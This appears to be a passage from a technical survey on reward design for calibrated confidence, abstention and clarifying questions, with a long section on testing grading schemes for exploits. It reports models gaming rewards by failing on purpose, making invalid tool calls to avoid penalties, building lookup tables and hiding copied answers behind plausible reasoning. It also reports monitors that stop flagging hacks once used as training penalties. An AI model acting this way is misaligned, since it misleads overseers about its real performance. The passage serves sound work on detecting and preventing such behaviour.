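A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged an F1 of 48.4% on four sets of multi-step questions, compared with 44.4% for a model trained on the same questions with only one reference answer per question.

This reward can still favor guessing. A well-formatted response with no right answer earns 0.1, and one with at least one right answer earns $1 - 0.4(1-F_1)$, which is never below 0.6. On a question with one reference answer, a list of five that includes it has an F1 of 1/3 and earns 0.73. A single answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $0.1 + 0.9p$ on average. If the model is certain that one of its five candidates is right, listing all five earns more on average unless it is more than 70% sure of the best one. The trained model did not do this, and gave only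 1.5 answers per question on average. Longer training or a stronger policy might lead the model to list extra guesses, and making the reward fall faster with extra answers would reduce the incentive.

Listing several answers is useful when the question has several meanings, but it is only repeated guessing when the model is unsure. The verifier can distinguish the two by substituting the stated reading, such as "What does the electricity cost per hour?", for the original question and checking the answer against the reference for that version. A reading fails if it doesn't specify a question. For example, Saparina and Lapata's model sometimes wrote "The question is ambiguous" as a reading and "Unknown" as its answer, which it had learned because some training references were "Unknown".

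### Rewarding a question by what it achieves

In Tong and colleagues' training, asking a question earned the full reward of 1.0, but nobody replied, so the policy could not learn whether a question was worth the user's time. It is better to have a simulated user reply, score the final answer, and deduct a small amount for each question.

The substitution test also works well when the model can ask for the missing value. The verifier draws *w* = 15 and reveals it only if the model asks how much water is in the pool. The correct answer is then 15 hours and €9. If each question deducts 0.1 from the score, asking and then answering correctly earns 0.9, a little less than giving the formula. If users dislike formulas, the designer can deduct points for those too.

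In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) used such a reward in a shopping task where the model has to identify the item a customer means. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one scored -1, and each question subtracted 0.1. When two items are equally likely, guessing scores 0 on average, and asking one question that settles which item is meant raises this to 0.9. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none and asked nothing in 74% of the ambiguous ones, and it scored lower than a policy that never asked.

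GRPO training started from a model that had learned to imitate an ideal questioner, and it did not improve that model. In one of five runs, the policy stopped asking a second question even when it needed one. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole conversation, so a redundant question gets as much credit as a useful one in the same conversation.

Training can teach a model to take a stated penalty into account when deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to choose between guessing, listing several answers and asking, given a penalty per question and per word. On ambiguous factual questions, it asked 55% of the time when there was no penalty for asking and 18% of the time when the penalty was 20 points out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash,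 which had no such training, asked more often as the penalty rose.

This worked better than the attempts to train one model on many abstention penalties. That may be because Berant and colleagues averaged each strategy's reward over all readings of a question before choosing which responses the model should imitate. A guess that happened to match one user's meaning therefore didn't count as a good strategy.

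The right penalty for asking a clarifying question also depends on what happens after a wrong answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a model estimated how much a reply would improve its answer and asked only if the improvement exceeded the penalty. When users could correct a wrong answer, the model asked fewer questions, because a quick attempt often worked as well as asking first.

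Indirect measures of a question's usefulness are easier to exploit. In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) included a bonus of 0.5 for a question whose reply changed the final answer, and a deduction of 0.3 otherwise. The model gets the bonus even if a right answer becomes wrong. *InfoPO* (2026), which rewards questions for the information they bring in, warns that a model could keep asking things like "Could you tell me more?" to get long replies. Scoring the final answer for correctness avoids both problems.

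### Conditions that evade the question

A policy can also exploit the reward by choosing its conditions badly.

A conditional answer can be true but useless if its condition never holds in practice, as in "If the pump breaks down at once, the pool will not fill." Under the betting rule, the average reward for this answer is close to zero. But when the other responses in a group have a negative average reward, training encourages it as much as "I don't know", although it looks more like an answer. The verifier should draw its test cases from realistic situations and deduct a small amount, perhaps 0.05, for each condition that none of them meets, so that "I don't know" scores higher.

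**Conditions that contain the answer.** "If filling takes 20 hours, the pump must run for 20 hours" can never be wrong. If 20 hours has a 60% chance of being right, this response averages +0.6, while a bare "20 hours" averages −0.6 with $\lambda = 3$. "If my calculation is correct, 20 hours" works the same way. The betting rule strongly rewards this trick, so the designer needs to block it. The designer can list the premises that a condition may mention, such as the water in the pool or the state of the leak, and grade the answer as if any other condition were absent. Where such a list is impractical, a separate model can read the condition without the question. If it can work out the answer from the condition alone, the response should score zero.

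A model can add a needless condition when answering a complete question, such as "If the pump really adds 4 cubic metres an hour, 20 hours" when the question already states the pump's rate. The condition always holds, so the response earns full marks, and a policy could learn to hedge every answer this way. The remedy is to train on pairs of questions, one with the premise missing and one with it supplied. Cao and colleagues built such pairs and also added irrelevant details to some incomplete questions, so that a model couldn't assume a longer question was complete.

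Asking for clarification should earn nothing on the complete version of the question. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) applies this rule to unambiguous requests, scoring 0 for asking and 1 for not asking. A right answer with a needless condition is still useful, so a deduction of about 0.1 seems enough. The designer should make an exception for figures that look wrong. If the question said that a 2-kilowatt garden pump adds 4,000 cubic metres an hour, a condition on that number would be the most useful part of the answer.

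## Scoring hedged claims in longer answers

A longer answer usually mixes solid claims with shaky ones. Suppose the pool's owner notices the water level dropping and asks whether it is safe to keep swimming, whether the pool has a leak, where the leak is, and what the repair will cost. A model replies:

*It is safe to keep swimming. The pool almost certainly has a leak, because evaporation can't explain such a large drop. The leak is probably in the pipework, and the repair may cost less than €300.*

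Suppose these four claims have a 95%, 90%, 60% and 50% chance of being true. If they are independent, the whole answer has only a 26% chance of being right. Giving just that figure would be accurate but nearly useless, because the owner couldn't tell that the swimming advice is reliable and the price is as likely to be wrong as right.

A finer scheme splits the answer into claims, checks each against evidence, identifies the confidence the model expressed in it, scores each claim, and combines the scores, though each step can introduce errors.

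### Splitting, checking and reading the hedge

The simplest unit is the sentence. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split each answer into sentences and label each one as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not factual. The last sentence about the pool makes two claims, so if the leak is in the pipework but the repair costs €400, no single label fits. *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also scored whole sentences, but its checker rated each one from 0 to 10, so a half-true sentence could get a 5. But a stated confidence of 5 is then as ambiguous as an expected mark of 0.5 for a whole answer.

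Splitting an answer into smaller claims makes the reward depend on where the splits fall. "The leak is in the pipework under the terrace" might have a 50% chance of being true. Under the reward from the section on stated confidence, an honest claim earns $p^2$ on average, so this one earns 0.25. If it is split into "the leak is in the pipework" (60%) and "the leak is under the terrace" (50%), the two claims together earn 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61.

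The splitter also has to separate the hedge from the claim. "The repair may cost less than €300" is true even if the bill comes to €400, so a checker given the whole sentence would probably pass it. A policy could then earn full marks by writing "may" everywhere. The checker should receive only "The repair costs less than €300", and the scoring script should treat "may" as the stated confidence.

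A true claim can fail because it isn't in the document used to check it. Wang and colleagues, for example, told their judge to label a factual sentence unsupported unless a clear passage backed it. The checker also makes mistakes. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trained a model to describe images in detail, human experts agreed with 87% of about 300 claim-level labels from Gemini 3 Pro. If a checker wrongly rejects 13% of true claims and the reward requires every claim to pass, an entirely true answer with 16 claims passes only 11% of the time. Adding or averaging the claim scores reduces the effect of each mistake, because it changes only one claim's score.

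A script can read a confidence figure directly, but a phrase such as "probably" must first be converted to a number, and readers disagree about which number it means. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed crowdworkers 80 hedged answers in each of seven languages and asked for the lowest and highest probability that each answer seemed to express. In English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers gave weak hedges higher figures than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave strong hedges lower ones. Terranova and colleagues therefore represent each phrase as a probability distribution instead of a single number. They predict the average reading of a new phrase from the most similar phrases in their collection, and these predictions are off by 7.5 points on average.

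Disagreement among readers about what a hedge means has little effect on the reward. If readers' figures for "probably" have a standard deviation of 10 points, scoring against each reader's figure instead of the average figure adds 0.01 to the mean squared error. A bigger risk is that the policy learns the designer's table of probabilities for hedging words. If the table lists "probably" as 80%, training teaches the policy to say "probably" when it is 80% sure, even if most readers take the word to mean 60%.

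### Summing, averaging, and dividing by what the question requires

With honest confidences, the four claims about the pool score 0.90, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.25 on average. The table shows three ways to combine these scores.

| Answer | Sum | Average per claim | Sum divided by four required points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four claims | 2.32 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Only the claims about swimming and the leak's existence | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
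| All four, plus ten trivial claims at 99% | 12.12 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Summing the claim scores encourages padding, because each trivial remark, such as "pools contain water", adds almost a full point. Averaging them encourages both omissions and padding. Dropping the location and the price raises the score from 0.58 to 0.86, although the owner asked about both, and adding ten trivial claims raises it just as much.

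Dividing by the number of points that the question requires, $K$, fixes both problems:

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[a_k - (q_k - a_k)^2\bigr].$$

Here $a_k$ is 1 if the claim on point $k$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $q_k$ is its stated confidence. A point the answer leaves out adds 0. The doubtful claim about the pipework now adds 0.09 instead of lowering the score, and remarks outside the list add nothing.

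This formula is a new, untested proposal. It doesn't penalize false claims outside the list. To fix this, the designer can subtract the squared error alone for each claim outside the list, so that before the division a true claim stated at 99% loses only 0.0001 and a false one loses 0.98. The grader should also score each point only once, or the policy will restate its safest claim.

Vagueness is harder to prevent. "The repair will cost between €50 and €5,000" might deserve 99% confidence and would score 0.98, while the more useful claim about €300 scores 0.25. The list therefore has to include the precision required for each answer.

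### A confidence score after every sentence

Zhang and colleagues trained two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a paragraph about a person, place or thing. Let $f_i$ be the checker's rating of sentence $i$ and $c_i$ the model's confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The main part of the reward is the logarithmic score, averaged over the $n$ sentences:

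$$r = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{f_i \ln c_i + (1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ only set the scale.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model when it scored the sentences of a fixed text. WildHallu covers topics from real chatbot conversations, and training used a separate part of it. The rank correlation measures how well the confidences rank the sentences by accuracy.

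| Method | WildHallu: calibration error | WildHallu: rank correlation | Biographies: calibration error | Biographies: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| Comparing several sampled answers | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Imitating the checker's ratings | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |

The untrained model's low calibration error on WildHallu means little because its confidence scores barely distinguished good sentences from bad ones. Reinforcement learning ranked the sentences about as well as the sampling method did, with far better calibration and in about a twentieth of the time. A squared-error reward gave a calibration error of 0.087 on WildHallu, compared with 0.108 for a reward based on the absolute gap. The training divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, which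 made models overconfident in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. This division seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because each reward averages over several sentences.

Like the Brier score alone, this reward gives a known falsehood marked 0 the same score as a true sentence marked 10. The published code adds a small bonus for truth, but with its settings a known falsehood still scores 31.6 and a certain truth 33.1, while an honest claim at 50% confidence averages 27.7. The policy could therefore increase its reward by replacing doubtful claims with deliberate falsehoods.

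That didn't happen. Answers averaged 134 words before training and 131 after, and their average factual rating went from 0.72 to 0.73. Training made only one pass over the data and changed less than 1% of the model's parameters, so longer training might still lead the model to exploit the loophole. Adding back a full point for each true claim, as the formula with $K$ does, would close it.

The evidence for the checker is also incomplete. GPT-4o's ratings of 312 sentences had a rank correlation of 0.88 with human ratings, but rank correlation can be high even if a checker is consistently too generous, which would teach the model to be overconfident. During reinforcement learning, the ratings came instead from a frozen copy of the small model itself. GPT-4o did rate the test answers, so the improvement isn't just agreement with the training checker.

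Scoring sentences separately doesn't make them consistent with each other. In one sample answer, a version of the model trained on pairs of better and worse scores described a 1993 US Supreme Court ruling on expert testimony. It gave 8 out of 10 to the false claim that a panel of scientific advisers now evaluates such evidence, then three sentences later gave 10 to the true claim that the trial judge acts as gatekeeper.

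### Support against coverage

Many rewards for factual writing ignore confidence and depend only on whether the evidence supports the answer. The strict reward in Wang and colleagues' experiments is 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted, and 0 otherwise. The answer about the pool would score 1 only 26% of the time, but 86% of the time without the location and the price, so the incentive to leave things out is even stronger than with averaging.

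To reward coverage, Wang and colleagues had two language models list the key points for each prompt and a third merge the lists. The share of required points that an answer covers counts for 80% of the coverage score $C$. Optional points count for the other 20%, but only once the answer covers every required point. The combined reward is

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,W,$$

where $G$ is the strict reward, and $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. An answer with one unsupported sentence loses the first term but keeps the rest.

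They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,000 prompts, half of which included a source document. The first three columns are averages over four sets of factual questions, and the last is the share of creative-writing comparisons won against a fixed opponent.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative writing: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
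| Strict support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Strict support, plus a bonus for more supported sentences and $W$ | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The strict reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but coverage fell by more than a quarter. On another model, it shortened answers so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for answers too short to judge. The model trained with the bonus for supported sentences wrote more sentences than the untrained model but covered fewer of the key points. This is the weakness of summing, seen in actual training, since a supported sentence earns the bonus whether or not it answers the question.

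Training on key points alone seems to make the model much less reliable partly because the all-or-nothing measure penalizes long answers. On FACTS Grounding, where questions come with a document, Gemini 3 Flash judged 46% of the untrained model's answers fully supported, with 9.7 factual sentences each. If errors are independent, about 92% of individual sentences were supported. The same calculation gives about 96% for the model trained on key points, whose answers had 28.5 factual sentences, and about 97% for both the strict and the combined reward. These are rough estimates, since answers vary in length and errors tend to cluster. They suggest that training on key points didn't make individual sentences less reliable, but made answers so long that most contained an error.

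The model trained with the combined reward did slightly better than the untrained model in every column. The same method produced the key points for training and testing, so part of the coverage gain may come from learning what such lists usually contain. The creative-writing result doesn't have that problem, but the judge may have favoured longer answers.

A designer who wants support and coverage should probably replace $G$ with a score for each claim. This would reduce the pressure to write less and leave room for honest doubt. $G$ penalizes a labeled guess as much as a confident invention.

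### A penalty for blanket hedging

A model can also avoid errors by never committing itself. A caption that says "red or orange" and "possibly a café" is hard to mark wrong. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro compares the model's caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image and counts the errors. Its instructions treat a hedge as an error when the image is clear and excuse it when the image is ambiguous. As a safeguard against hedging that the judge misses, the scheme multiplies the final reward by

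$$e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\;n_{\text{amb}}-n_{\text{free}})}, \qquad n_{\text{free}} = \left\lfloor\frac{\text{number of words}}{90}\right\rfloor.$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ counts phrases from a fixed list, including "possibly", "might be", "around", "hard to tell" and "A or B". Longer captions can include more hedges without penalty because they contain more uncertain details. A 250-word caption can include two. With three it loses about 10% of the reward, and with seven it loses 39%.

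The penalty cut the trained model's hedging phrases by about half, from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, but didn't clearly make its captions more accurate. On 160 test images, false claims per caption fell from 1.60 to 1.52, while omissions rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger set, the model's captions had 0.52 more errors than the reference captions when it was trained without the penalty, and 0.68 more when it was trained with it.

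The multiplication is safe only because this reward can't be negative. If the reward could be negative, like the one with squared errors, hedging would reduce the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, multiplying −0.8 by 0.61 gives −0.49.

One objection to counting hedging words is that it penalizes honest doubt. The answer about the pool has fewer than 90 words, so it gets no free hedges, and "probably" and "may" would reduce its reward by 18%. Deleting both words would restore the reward but make the answer less honest. The judge's instructions are better in this respect because they depend on whether the evidence is clear.

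Stating confidence as a number can avoid this problem, since the reward can compare the number with the truth. If the model states 50% for all four claims about the pool, the formula with $K$ gives it an average score of 0.49. Stating 100% for all four gives 0.48, and stating its actual confidence in each gives 0.58. Since honest figures score higher than hedging everything or claiming certainty about everything, the designer doesn't need a separate penalty for either. Vague content, such as the wide price range, remains a problem.

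### Do hedges in words match a model's reliability?

The case for stating confidence as a percentage depends on training, because models use percentages badly without it. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and converted the models' hedges into probabilities using the crowdworkers' readings. Stated percentages had the worst calibration of all the methods, including hedges. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to the answer options had the best. Hedges were also poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.49 in a smaller test without answer options.

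A model might still use each hedge consistently, so that its "perhaps" always expressed the same level of confidence, even if people read it differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They sampled further responses to each question and took the share that didn't contradict a sentence as the model's confidence in it. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences with the same hedge to get the hedge's meaning for each model and question set.

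These meanings held up fairly well on new questions from the same set but less well on other sets, where GPT-5's average error rose from 11 to 26 percentage points. Different hedges also expressed similar levels of confidence. For many models, the ranking of hedges seemed consistent across sets largely because unhedged sentences ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a hedge from these models often means little more than "less sure than usual". Hedges may track actual correctness even less well, because the study measured consistency between samples, which misses errors that a model makes every time.

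A designer could estimate from checked answers how often claims with each hedge are right, and use those rates as the translation table. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that such a table would need redoing for every kind of question, and training would change how the model uses hedges anyway. It seems simpler to train the model to give a probability for each claim. If users prefer words, ordinary code can turn 60% into "probably", using a table based on how readers understand the word in their language. Because the code chooses the hedge, the model can't increase its reward by choosing a different one.

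## Testing a grading scheme for exploitable rewards

Rewards that look sensible individually can reinforce the wrong behavior when combined. A designer can find many such faults before training, with some arithmetic and a few dozen test responses. Others appear only once a policy starts to exploit them, so some checks have to run during and after training.

### Writing out every reward

Suppose a designer picks four rewards for the pool problem: 1 for a complete answer, 0.3 for one verified half, 0 for abstaining, and −0.5 for a wrong answer that the model doesn't flag as doubtful. This list omits two cases that a policy could exploit.

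A model could exploit the scheme by flagging its answers as uncertain if a flagged answer earned full credit when right and lost nothing when wrong. A model with probability $p$ of being right would then average $p$ by flagging everything and $1.5p - 0.5$ by answering plainly, so flagging would score higher at every $p$ below 1. Treating a flagged number as a blank fixes this, because the user still sees the guess but the model gains nothing from it.

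The other is a response that the script can't read. When Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, it at first discarded examples containing an invalid tool call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The full list for the pool might then look like this.

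| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers right | "20 hours, €12" | 1 |
| One right, the other blank or flagged | "20 hours, cost unknown" | 0.3 |
| No number without a flag | "I don't know" | 0 |
| Any unflagged wrong number | "20 hours, €6" | −0.5 |
| Unreadable | "{" | −0.5 |

The next step is to work out which response has the highest expected reward at each level of knowledge. Let $h$ be the probability that the model's time is right, and $p$ the probability that both numbers are right. A full answer earns $1.5p - 0.5$ on average, and an answer giving only the time earns $0.8h - 0.5$.

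| Chance the time is right | Chance the cost is right if the time is | Full answer | Time only | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | +0.40 | +0.30 | Full answer |
| 100% | 40% | +0.10 | +0.30 | Time only |
| 90% | 60% | +0.31 | +0.22 | Full answer |
| 50% | 90% | +0.18 | −0.10 | Full answer |
| 50% | 50% | −0.13 | −0.10 | Abstain |

A full answer beats abstaining when $p$ is above 1/3, so the model should sometimes answer even when it is probably wrong. That is reasonable if the user can check the answer in seconds, but not if they will rely on it to leave a pump running overnight. With a penalty of 3, the threshold would be 0.75.

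A full answer has a higher expected score than a half answer that is certain to be correct when $p$ is above 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. This threshold is easier to defend, as long as half an answer really is worth 0.3 to the user. If it is worth 0.5, the threshold should be 0.67. In general, the threshold is $(c+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, where $c$ is the credit for a half answer and $\lambda$ is the penalty for a wrong one.

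The calculation also shows a flaw in the scheme. A model that is 50% sure of the time should withhold it if it has no cost to give, but should state it together with a cost, even though adding a second number can only make a mistake more likely. This happens because half an answer given alone earns only 0.3 if right but loses the full 0.5 if wrong, so the model needs 62.5% confidence to state it. Cutting the penalty for a wrong half given alone to 0.15 lowers that threshold to 1/3 as well.

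The penalty also causes a problem during training. A model that gets the time right but the cost right only 40% of the time earns an average of 0.3 by stopping at the time and 0.1 by attempting both. Stopping is the right choice for a finished model, but a model in training would stop attempting the cost before learning to calculate it, much as Shang and colleagues' models settled on the easier constraint. Without a penalty, attempting both earns more than stopping when $p > 0.3$, so one option is to introduce the penalty only after accuracy has stopped rising.

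If the scheme also scores stated confidence, the calculation needs to cover every confidence level the model may state. That would reveal the problem with a reward such as Brier-2, under which Tan and colleagues saw models fail on purpose.

### Cheap responses

The arithmetic assumes that the verifier and the grader apply the rules correctly. The designer can test that by writing responses that require no work on the problem and running them through the actual software.

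| Cheap response | Pool example | Fault that would reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | | The script assigns a default mark or drops the response |
| Restated question | "The pool holds 60 cubic metres and the pump adds 4 an hour." | The grader credits any relevant number |
| Blanket hedge | "Perhaps 20 hours and perhaps €12, but either may be wrong." | Flagged numbers earn credit when right |
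| Every option listed | "15, 20 or 30 hours, and €6, €12 or €18." | The script looks for the reference anywhere in the answer |
| Copied criteria | "This answer uses the net rate and gets the right cost for the stated hours." | The grader accepts a claim to have met a criterion |
| Same answer to every question | "20 hours, €12" | Many questions share one answer |

None of these should earn more on average than "I don't know", and none should beat an honest attempt on questions where the designer wants the model to try. On other questions, a blank should score higher than an attempt. For example, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of being right averages −0.2. The comparison with honest attempts should therefore use questions that the current model gets right more than a third of the time.

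Such tests would have caught serious mistakes in a real training run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes teams of agents trained on 147 task environments, and its developers had to fix 16 that gave high rewards for a constant answer or a copy of the input. In one, the agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, and printing "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score. A chemistry task asked which ingredients would produce a given molecule. Submitting the molecule itself scored 0.67 because a product resembles its ingredients, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

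The test set should include random answers too. One cryptography task multiplied the share of valid cases that a program accepted by the share of invalid cases that it rejected. Accepting everything gives 1 × 0 = 0, which looks safe, but tossing a coin gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The developers calculated that a coin-tossing program would have scored eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation. One of their remedies for such tasks is Youden's index:

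$$J = \text{share of valid cases accepted} + \text{share of invalid cases rejected} - 1.$$

It is 1 for a perfect program and averages 0 for both constant and random answers.

### Tricks that nobody listed

A designer can also have a capable model look for ways to score well without solving the problem. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes doing this before training the model on programming tasks. The developers showed an agent some known exploits, such as recovering the solution from leftover files, and had it search for others. It found many that they had not seen in earlier training. Each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses, and they continued until the agent found no more. During the training that followed, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts. This low rate can't be attributed entirely to the search, because the grader also set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero.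 The figure also excludes undetected hacks.

Fixing one exploit may only lead the policy to find another. In one *Avalon-M1* task, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. To catch stored answers, the developers tested the compilers on copies of the public test programs with renamed variables and different spacing. One agent built a lookup table that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. Deeper changes to the programs made the table miss 98.6% of the time, but the developers consider freshly generated programs the only complete fix.

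A search that finds no exploits is only weak evidence that none exist. If a policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. A training run with 768 responses per step would produce about 38 examples within 500 steps and reward each one.

How often a model hacks before training is also a poor predictor of when hacking will become common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes and looked for the step at which half of the responses were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that step. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the typical step for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model.

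Two of their findings are useful even without a simulator. Ordering the questions from easy to hard made hacking worse, and sampling more responses per question made it start sooner. Large groups of responses apparently help a policy find rare exploits as well as rare full solutions.

### Curves to watch during training

The average reward rises whether the policy is improving or cheating, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker grader. These curves are more informative than the average reward.

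| Curve | Warning pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by difficulty | Falls on hard questions and holds on easy ones | The model fails deliberately where its chances are poor |
| Abstention and clarifying questions | Rise on questions the model can answer when forced to | It is avoiding the penalty |
| Claims and conditions per answer | Rise while the number of required points covered stays flat | Padding, or conditions that make an answer trivially true |
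| Length | Rises with the reward while accuracy stays flat | Padding |
| Share of responses at one partial mark | A spike grows at one exact value | A constant answer, or a model stuck on the easy half |
| Training grader's mark minus an independent grader's | Widens | The policy is exploiting the training grader's mistakes |

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to code. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Some clarifying questions are useful, so reading individual conversations might not have revealed the problem. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the share of responses with an edit was dropping steeply, and changed the reward.

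Spikes in the scores are easy to find automatically. In the WebAssembly task, 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly the score earned by printing "error" every time. The developers looked for such clusters every one to three days and also examined what the three best sessions in each environment had produced. A spike at 0.3 in the pool scheme would also require reading the responses. If they work out the time and leave the cost blank, the model has not progressed past the easy half, but if they all contain the same text, it has found a trick for earning that score.

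The gap between graders has the best experimental support, because Wang and colleagues could measure it exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a grader that gave a secret bonus for one feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and also recorded the mark without the bonus. They dated the start of hacking to the step when the gap had widened and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. Hacking began in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, the feature then spread rapidly within 100 steps. An independent grader that marks a sample every 25 steps or so would probably catch this in time, but one that runs every few hundred steps might not.

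They also found a rough way to predict which tricks the policy learns first. It picked up features that were about as common in good responses as in bad ones during the first 60 steps earlier than features found mainly in bad responses. Self-praise appeared mainly in bad responses, and the policy discovered it only after about 460 steps. This evidence comes from only six runs, but the measurement is easy to make, and features that often accompany good answers deserve the closest monitoring.

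### What monitors missed

Many developers have a language model read responses for signs of cheating. In the same six runs, monitors that judged each training step separately raised no alarm in three, all on medical questions. Letting them see the reward didn't help. An agent that compared early responses with late ones found the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. But it could search logs that included later steps, so the result doesn't show that it would have raised the alarm in time to stop the run.

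Reading a model's reasoning can also fail to reveal cheating because the reasoning can look innocent. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) put the right answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. Their 3-billion-parameter model learned to copy the number and write a plausible derivation around it. The length of its reasoning and its distance from the starting model changed much as they did in a run without cheating, so neither measure revealed the copying.

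A test for this copying cuts the model's reasoning short at several points, forces an answer each time, and records the average reward. A model that needs its reasoning earns little until near the end, while one that has copied the answer earns the reward almost at once. The test flags a response if it earns its reward earlier than the untrained model typically did. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, the test scored close to 1 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning. In programming, the test scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. The test should also flag memorized answers, though it may raise false alarms as a model gets better at solving problems quickly. It can't be used on models that write no reasoning.

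A monitor may also stop working if it is used in training. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared two uses of monitors. When the monitor's output served as a direct penalty in the training objective, the monitor no longer flagged any of 278 known hacks after training. This result held for all four kinds of monitor and in all three repetitions. Monitors that only adjusted the reward still caught nearly all of the hacks. A designer can't know in advance how well a given monitor will still work after training, so it is safest to keep at least one grader out of training and never use its scores to choose rewards.

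Some habits are so harmless in any single response that no monitor looks for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates one that went unexplained for months. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and no evaluation or training metric flagged the change. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. When the researchers compared responses to the same task, those with goblins or gremlins scored higher on the reward for that personality in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

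For any grading scheme, a script can list the words and phrases that have become more common since training began, then check whether responses containing them receive higher rewards than other responses to the same question. For the pool, these might include "the balance of flows" or "consult a professional". This check works without knowing what the policy is exploiting, but it will miss tricks that don't change the wording.

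### Checking the finished model

After training, people should mark a random sample of responses and the responses with the highest rewards, without seeing the automatic marks. The random sample shows how common a problem is. If 100 random responses contain no exploit, the true rate is probably below 3%, and if 300 contain none, it is probably below 1%. The highest-reward responses can't be used to estimate a rate, but exploits are most likely to appear there.

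With partial credit, the training grader's bias is how much its scores exceed the correct ones on average. The designer should measure it on a random sample of responses from both the untrained and the trained model. If the bias rises from 0.05 before training to 0.20 afterwards, 0.15 of the gain in training score came from the grader's mistakes.

Markers should judge the response as its user would, not only against the training criteria. *MiMo-V2.6* reviewed code this way and found that policies rewarded mainly for passing tests increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed checks and added settings that only the evaluation needed. The programs passed the tests but were harder to maintain.

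The last check uses new tasks, with criteria written by someone else and answers graded by a different family of models. If the policy gains much more on the training tasks than on these, it has probably learned the grader's habits, though the new tasks may also be harder. Changing only the suspected source of an exploit is a clearer test. Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one, which a model that copies will repeat but a model that solves the task can ignore. In the pool problem, one could change the rate at which water leaks out to 2 cubic metres an hour and see whether the model still answers 20 hours.

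### Whether exploits spread to other behaviour

A policy that learns a trick on one kind of task may use it on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models trained to cheat on a number puzzle also cheated in unfamiliar domains. A habit of mentioning goblins spread in a similar way in OpenAI's models. The reward behind it applied only under the "Nerdy" personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality.

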